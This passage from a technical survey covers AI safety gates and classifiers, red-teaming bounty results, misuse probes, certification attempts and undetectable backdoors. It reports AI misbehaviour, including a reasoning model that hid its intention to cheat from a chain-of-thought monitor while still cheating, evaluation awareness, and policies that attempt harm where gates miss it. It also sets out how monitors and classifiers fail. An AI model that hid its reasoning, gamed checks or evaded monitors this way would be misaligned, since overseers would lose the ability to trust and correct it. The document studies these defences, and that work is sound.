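The guarantee also requires that every action pass through the gate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that if a policy can bypass the gate in a fraction p of cases, the violation rate is at least p times the rate at which the policy picks unsafe actions. The gate does not limit how often the policy picks them. A rule that waives the check whenever the policy reports high confidence is also a bypass, because the policy could report high confidence every time. If there are no bypasses, a bad policy does not make the system less safe, but it does make it less useful because the gate blocks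 more of the policy's proposals.

Many safety rules are hard to turn into a gate of this kind. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for a coding agent with the agent's built-in permission controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the permission patterns don't inspect. The hospital could derive an exact gate for a form with boxes for the dose and kidney function. For free text, it would first need a network to fill in the boxes, and that network could make mistakes.

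### Which checks suit which network

Labelled tests suit a gate partly because developers can reuse them. A clinician's verdict on a question and answer is still valid after the hospital retrains the gate, so a program can rerun the test in minutes. If the hospital retrains the assistant instead, it writes new answers that someone has to judge.

Adversarial training also applies directly to a gate. An attacker needs a dangerous answer that scores below the threshold, and can use the score to see how close each attempt comes. To attack the policy, the attacker has to get it to write something dangerous. Attacking the gate alone may waste effort on answers the policy would never produce. Attacking the two together gives a better idea of what could reach a patient.

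The search for hidden objectives mainly concerns the policy, which may have learned to plan over many steps. For a gate, interpretability is used more narrowly, to check which features the verdict depends on. A gate that runs on a general language model may be worth checking in both ways.

Proof may reach a small gate, or the last layer of a larger one. Suppose the last layer computes w · h + b from the activations h and blocks an answer when the result is positive. If each activation can move by up to ε from its value in h₀, the lowest possible score is exactly

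w · h₀ + b − ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

With weights 2 and −1, b = −2 and activations 3 and 1, the score is 3. If each activation can move by up to 0.5 in either direction, the lowest score is 3 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, so the gate blocks the answer for every combination of activations in that range. A program can do this calculation for thousands of activations almost instantly. Like the proofs about sentence classifiers, the calculation doesn't cover the layers that produce the activations.

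### What a sound gate leaves unchecked

Suppose the hospital's gate blocks any answer that recommends more than the patient's daily limit. The assistant could still, in three separate answers, tell a patient with a limit of 40 milligrams to take 20 in the morning, 20 at lunch and 20 before bed. Each answer is below the limit, but the total is 60. The gate would need the patient's history to catch this.

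Saunders and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing catastrophes that the agent could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A shield can look ahead because it has a model of what may happen next, but nobody has a comparable model of what patients will do.

Harm can also spread across several agents. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the second agent's gate receives the instructions as if a user had written them, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the gate when the first agent hands over the task and again when the second agent returns its results.

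Some harm doesn't show in the text. "Take 30 milligrams" may be safe or dangerous, depending on a blood test that neither the question nor the answer mentions. Claude Code's gate doesn't read the results of the agent's tools, so when the agent is about to cancel a job, the gate can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Edits to files inside the user's project don't go through the gate, because the user can review them later, so the gate couldn't block a subtle security flaw that the agent wrote into one of those files.

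Blocking an action also doesn't show why the policy attempted it. Anthropic lists four possible reasons for a dangerous command: excessive eagerness to help, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. The gate responds the same way in all four cases. In the Pong experiment, the agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone never reached it once the Blocker was in place, so on the screen it would have looked as safe as an agent that had learned to stay away. A reviewer could tell the two apart from a log of blocked moves, but a policy that attempted harm only where the gate was likely to miss it would leave few entries in the log.

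## What checks on real gate classifiers have found

Anthropic and Google have each published tests of gates they built for their own chat models. These gates screen for misuse, such as requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers, so the people trying to get past them are users. A third group trained three similar classifiers and tried to prove that they catch harmful text.

### Training a gate from written rules

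Anthropic's gates learn from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a constitution on chemical weapons, which allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics helps keep the classifier from blocking everything about chemistry.

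A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then used models to translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and invent new attacks. The team also added harmless material from contractors.

With this method, people write rules instead of labelling thousands of examples, so they can cover a new danger quickly. But any gap in the rules, like the missing kidney limit in the hospital's guideline, carries over to every example.

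The 2025 system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One read the user's input. The other read only the policy's output and updated its score after each token, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

### The first red-teaming exercise

Sharma and colleagues were most worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to give detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer them. A language model graded each answer by how detailed it was compared with answers from a model without safeguards.

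About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine reports answered more than six questions. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a bug in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

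The gate in this exercise refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. The team then trained a more practical version on the chemical-weapons rules. Together with the policy's own refusals, it stopped 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the policy alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 19 of them. But the bounty hunters had never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of red teaming tested a different system from the one with the 0.38% figure. With the same improvements and the broader rules from the bounty programme, the gate refused about 1.74% of traffic.

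Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the exercise aimed only at universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that answered some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The team acknowledges that this assumes the steps are independent, but an attack that works on one question may well work on the next. Partial answers could also be enough for someone who already knows most of the steps.

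Anthropic next invited the public to attack a demonstration version from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

By January 2026 Anthropic had a new design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that some attacks got past the old one because each classifier judged only one side of the conversation. Such attacks also made the policy less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that damaged the answers even less.

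The team first introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers.

The next version, a cascade, saved most of that cost. A small classifier reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that makes the decision. As in Claude Code's two-stage gate, the second stage can correct the first one's false alarms but not its misses. If the first classifier misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second misses a share m₂ of the harmful ones it receives, the cascade's miss rate is

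m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

With m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 5%, the two classifiers together miss 6.9% of attacks, and even a perfect second classifier could not bring that below 2%. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red teaming.

In the final version, a probe on the policy's activations replaces the small classifier and costs almost nothing to run. Training it was harder, because each label covers a whole exchange and the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful answer and a harmless one open with the same 50 words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on those words, although nothing in them is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at token t by

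wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system combines the two raw scores:

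z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, so a confident probe can outweigh a doubtful classifier.

Combining two gates helps most if they make different mistakes. The team tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used in training. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The team chose the best weighting of the two scores on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

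### What the attack counts show

Paid red teamers attacked all four systems, this time trying to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Policy it guarded | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per million queries (95% interval) |
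|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The intervals in the table assume that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate. For the final system, the upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at most one failure in 198,000 queries. At that rate, the expected number of failures is 5.57, because e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) ≈ 0.025. This is about 28 failures per million queries.

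All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined failures. The evidence that the redesign helped is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled, with 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the oldest, a difference this large in their favour would occur only about 4% of the time. These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because red teamers build on their earlier attempts, so their queries are not independent.

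The conditions also changed between campaigns. The systems guarded three different policies, though the team thinks this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, the maximum reward rose to $35,000, four of the eight questions were new, and participants received sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. If so, the improvement is larger than the table shows. However, the final system received fewer than a third as many queries as the first.

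Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, searchers like these would find fewer than one every 580 hours or so. In the oldest system, four of the 13 failures were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find.

Such a limit applies only to similar searchers. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade either, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. People have also bypassed the guards on later models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes one bypass that preceded a three-week withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

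### Flags in ordinary traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old two-classifier design refused 0.073% of traffic in production, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, with a different constitution and policy. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused even less than the final system flagged, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system's main advantage over the cascade is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power.

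A flag rate mixes correct and mistaken flags. If a share h of traffic is harmful, and m and f are the miss and false-alarm rates, then

flag rate = h · (1 − m) + (1 − h) · f.

When harmful requests are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means f can't be much above 0.05%. This rate puts no useful limit on m, because a gate that missed every harmful request could have the same flag rate.

The average can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused more unnecessary refusals on chemistry questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stricter filters in June 2026. When a journalist asked it "What is protein?", the system switched him to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The system answered the same question normally soon afterwards. A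 biology student would see far more of these errors than the average user.

To estimate misses in real traffic, developers need a second way to find harmful conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. The check isn't a gate, since it runs after Claude has answered. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate would be 20 times the final gate's entire flag rate, but false alarms don't block users when flags only lead to a review.

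The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. But the same model takes part in the conversation and assesses it, so a user who persuaded it that a request was harmless may also have influenced its assessment.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

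*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Anthropic's redesign, reports tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input, and don't examine its answers. Detection is difficult because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend one.

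The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then also tested them on other kinds of input. Very long prompts caused the worst failures. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

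Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design the team selected for further study takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average.

| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
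|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
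| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The selected probe had never trained on long prompts, so its low miss rate on them shows that a better design can make up for missing training data. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times more expensive. Neither approach solved the other problems. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks even though it had trained on such conversations, and it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

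Part of this results from how the team chose to set the thresholds. It gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. The weighting also means that a probe can score well overall while missing a large share of some kinds of attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% on the team's combined error measure, fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04%, although it missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks.

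The team also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini and had a slightly lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade, which can only clear an exchange or pass it on, this probe can also flag a prompt itself.

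Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. However, the error rates in the table come from test sets rather than the deployed system. The team also says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### An attempt to certify guardrail classifiers

All of these results depend on which attacks people tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues instead tried to obtain proofs for three classifiers that detect toxic text. They had trained the classifiers themselves from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so none was a gate in commercial use.

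They could not verify whole networks of this size, so they looked only at the last layer, which turns a list of activations x into a score σ(w · x + b). To define what the classifier should catch, they ran 10,000 known harmful examples through each network, recorded the activations just before the last layer, and drew a box around them. If the ith activation lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest raw score in the box is

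z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢ · lᵢ, wᵢ · uᵢ) + b.

This extends the earlier calculation for a gate's last layer by giving each activation its own range. The minimum, z_min, uses the lower end of an activation's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. Because σ is increasing, the lowest final score is σ(z_min). If that is above the threshold, the classifier catches every point in the box.

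Take two activations with weights 2 and −1, a bias b of 0.5, and a box in which the first activation lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 3. The worst corner is (1, 3), so

z_min = 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38.

With a threshold of 0.5, there is no certificate. If the second activation were at most 1, the lowest raw score would be 1.5 and the lowest final score would be 0.82, so the whole box would pass.

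Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each classifier and then several smaller ones around clusters of examples, at two thresholds. None of the boxes led to a certificate, because every configuration contained points that the classifier would let through.

Ordinary testing had already shown that the single boxes would fail. Some of the 10,000 harmful examples scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, and a box that contains such an example can't pass. Kezins and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the failures are real and not just a result of drawing the boxes too large. The failures are real on the study's labels, but running the classifier on the examples would have been enough to find them. The proof would have added something only if all the known examples had passed.

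Some of the labels are debatable too. In one low-scoring exchange, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks and the model's reply is a bland comment about a collection of articles. Whether a gate should block that exchange depends on whether the rule covers the user's message or only the model's reply.

The boxes also described harmful text poorly. Only 23% of new harmful examples fell inside the box for Llama, because an example is outside if any one of its thousands of activations is out of range. As with the boxes around paraphrases, a failing point may not match any real sentence, and Kezins and colleagues can't translate it back into text to check. Their method also skips all the earlier layers, so even a successful certificate would not have shown that a newly worded harmful message ends up inside the box.

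Their second method replaces the boxes with a probability distribution. It fits one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters to the harmful activations and calculates how much of the distribution scores above the threshold. For a single cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the raw score has mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. If the score's mean and variance are both 1 and the threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0, about 84% of the cluster is above it.

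At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, this coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages apply to the fitted clusters and don't closely match the classifiers' behaviour on actual text. On 100 harmful examples from the same dataset, BERT caught 86 and Llama caught all 100. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps, so the clusters probably fit the activations badly.

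Kezins and colleagues also set a threshold at the lowest score of any of the 100 harmful test examples, so that each classifier caught all of them. This threshold was lower for BERT and GPT-2, and their coverage rose to 100% and 98%. But BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless examples, and GPT-2 flagged 83. Llama's two thresholds were the same, so its coverage stayed at 80%, and it flagged three harmless examples.

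## Whether the checks make up for one another's limits

Developers can run several of these methods on the same network and hope that each catches what the others miss. Christiano took encouragement from this idea in his 2018 post. He expected verification to give only partial solutions, but he thought the approaches were complementary, which made it more plausible that some combination would eventually work. The argument has three premises:

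1. Every method misses some failures.
2. Different methods miss different failures.
3. Using one method doesn't make another less reliable.

The first premise holds for every method in use, including proof, which covers only a stated set of inputs. Some evidence also supports the second. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, the model's written reasoning and the natural language autoencoder each revealed signs of evaluation awareness that the other did not. Developers can also use the results of one method in another. For example, once an interpretability tool reveals a failure, they can write training examples that trigger it.

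Shah agreed that the same methods seemed to remove some additional failures, and he wanted more research on them, but he saw little reason to expect that combining them would give a worst-case guarantee.

### Failures that every check misses

Suppose the hospital runs three checks on its assistant, and each misses 10% of the assistant's failures. If the misses are independent, only 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of failures get past all three.

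Now suppose 5% of failures escape every check because the clinicians' guideline leaves out the kidney limit. Clinicians use the guideline to mark the test answers, pharmacists use it to decide which of their attacks succeeded, and researchers train a probe on the resulting labels. If s is the share of failures that no check can catch, and uᵢ is the miss rate of check i on the rest, then

Pr[all three miss] = s + (1 − s) · u₁ · u₂ · u₃.

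Each check still misses 10% of failures overall. Half of those misses come from the guideline, so the miss rate on the remaining failures is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The formula then gives 5.01%, about 50 times the figure for independent checks.

Measuring the miss rates more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because the hospital would measure them against the same labels and so wouldn't count the kidney cases as failures. Each check would appear to miss 5.3%, and multiplying the three rates would give 0.015%, which is more than 300 times too low. Multiplying the miss rates of a policy and a gate can go wrong in the same way.

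A check's source of evidence can matter more than its accuracy. A fourth check based on the guideline couldn't bring the total below 5%, however accurate it was otherwise. A crude program that looked up each patient's kidney function and missed half of all failures, whatever their cause, would reduce the total to 2.5%.

Evaluation awareness can also affect several checks at once. Ordinary tests and red-team attacks both put the model in artificial situations. If the model behaves well because it detects this, a reviewer who reads its reasoning in those situations sees the same good behaviour.

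To combine checks sensibly, developers need to know what share of failures each one catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the test catches 60% or 99% of failures. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is 3%/0.6 = 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. Audits of planted flaws, such as AuditBench, give only a rough estimate of the share a check catches.

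### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor built with cryptography is a more extreme example of a flaw that defeats several checks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount. If the hospital bought its gate from such a company, anyone with the key could get any answer released.

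"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the output the attacker wants if certain small details of the input form a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. An investigator who can only run the two classifiers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which they differ. Random testing and red teaming would therefore fail, although someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check.

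The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data, but it works only for simple kinds of network. In one of these, the training method computes many random features of the input and learns how to combine them. The malicious company uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

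This creates a problem for formal verification too. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to the input can fool them. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, there are also classifiers that can be fooled on every input but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the robust ones. A sound verifier must never certify the backdoored classifiers. If an efficient verifier did this and often certified the robust ones, its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart, and the backdoor would be detectable. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the robust classifiers.

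Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature version survive gradient descent. They also study adding random noise to each input to disrupt the hidden signal. This helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes.

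These results assume a malicious trainer and standard conjectures in cryptography. The result for backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights covers networks far simpler than a chat assistant, and it is not yet known which popular training methods allow such backdoors. Wurm notes that the cryptographic result and his own classification of backdoor detection don't imply each other. The cryptographic result concerns particular, carefully constructed backdoors, while his concerns the hardest cases of the general problem.

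The result is also weaker when the attacker can only tamper with labels, which is the more obvious risk for a network that learns from human feedback. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that tampering with labels alone cannot hide a trigger with cryptographic strength. The network has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. The proof extends to poisoned preference data by treating the training of the reward model and the policy as one procedure.

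Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. For the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. For the other, which was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. The theorem also concerns working out the trigger rule from such examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

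### When a defender can win

The 2022 result concerns a defender who must decide whether a network has a backdoor without seeing an input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge one particular input when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
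2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The attacker's method must work for a random trigger, because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

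With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, or one half if that is higher. Here c is a constant, d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, d·ε is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If d is 10 billion, d·ε is 1,000 and the guarantee falls to one half, which is no better than guessing.

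The winning strategy relies on the backdoor being rare. The defender draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs and labels them with the suspect function. With at least 80% probability, the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender then learns a new function from the labeled sample and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this process many times and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

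This strategy can take exponential time. A fast version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs. Their attacker uses obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two that behave identically.

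For some classes of functions, such as decision trees, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the function. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree of limited size, a random input seldom goes through many questions, but a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long series. The defender therefore only needs to count the questions that the suspicious input went through. Like interpretability, this defence examines how the function reached its answer, and it needs no extra samples.

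Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. They point out that the analogy is flawed because their attacker has to cope with a random trigger, while a model that picked up its behaviour during ordinary training does not. Learning a new function from the model's outputs is also an unsatisfying defence, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour. However, developers have the training data and a full record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the obfuscated example, the attacker's original key would reveal the trigger immediately.

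A defender may not need to detect the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and uses P to add the results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one pair x and y gains nothing, because the defender almost never runs P on that pair.

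The method works only if the correct answers have a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, and certain functions of yes-or-no variables. No such structure is known for whether an answer about a painkiller is dangerous, so the hospital couldn't split a patient's question into random ones and add up the results.

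### What happens when training uses a check

The third premise fails most clearly when developers train a network to pass a check, because the network may learn to fail in ways the check doesn't detect. Christiano therefore warns that repeated selection against an interpretability tool might leave only failures that people can't understand.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a simple numerical example. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains a model, tests it once at the end and sees it pass, Bayes' rule gives

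0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

But suppose a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a tiny change to pass it. If the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make that change. Almost every model will then pass, and a model that passes will still have about a 10% chance of being aligned.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. When they penalised it for reasoning that a monitor flagged, it learned to leave out its intention to cheat but kept cheating. The researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model's work. This removes the direct pressure, but training that rewards only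 the final answer can still change how a model reasons.

The results for probes vary more, partly because some probes are harder to evade than others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner on monitors that face an adversary. In that work, monitors that judged each token separately became highly vulnerable, but probes that took the highest score over the whole text, or learned which tokens to attend to, remained robust.

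A probe can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. The same paper cites a 2026 study of four models that had gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. On unfamiliar material, the probes' average score fell to 0.376. Guessing would give 0.5, so on average the probes got the order wrong more often than right, which would be odd if the information had simply disappeared.

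*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for such scores. If a truth probe is trained only on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the expected answer, so the probe may learn to detect the expected one. In a yes-or-no task where the model is supposed to lie, the expected answer is always false, and the probe is wrong every time. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive conversations scored a perfect 1.000 in the same layer where the original probes scored near zero, so the information was still in the network and the original probes had learned the wrong signal. This held even for a model that had learned through rewards to lie and did so in every trial where it was supposed to.

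### Keeping a check in reserve

Instead of training on a check, a developer can hold it back until training is finished. In the example with the 50% result, the developer can throw away any model that fails the test and train a new one with another idea. About 18% of models pass, so this takes five or six attempts on average. The model that finally passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned, because rejecting whole models doesn't train any of them to pass.

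This calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A reader of the post objected that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only

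0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 10%.

If two models fail before the third passes, it is about 1%. The failures are evidence that none of the ideas works, so a developer who reports only the final pass leaves out important evidence.

The benefit is also small if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned models, passing raises a model's chance of being aligned to about 2%. Passing three such tests would raise it to 7.5%, but only if the tests' errors are independent, so this result also depends on the second premise.

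Developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, rather than choosing at random, so information from the test gradually gets into the model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* accepts this, but argues that ordinary machine learning has the same problem with validation data, and that it does much less harm there than training on the data directly.

Other researchers doubt that every good check should be kept out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are better saved for later checks. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also says that it can be useful to develop fixes with the help of a detector, or even to train against it,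 and that this is likely to be more useful when the detector is more robust. Afterwards, however, it is hard to tell whether training has removed the problem or only the signal that the detector picks up. Researchers have proposed testing this directly by training models with planted flaws against one detection method, then measuring whether the other methods have become worse at finding any remaining misbehaviour.

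Both approaches need some check that isn't used in training, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. The hospital could, for example, train its gate on the pharmacists' attacks and reserve a second team, with different methods and access to the patients' medical records, for a single test at the end.

### Audits before release

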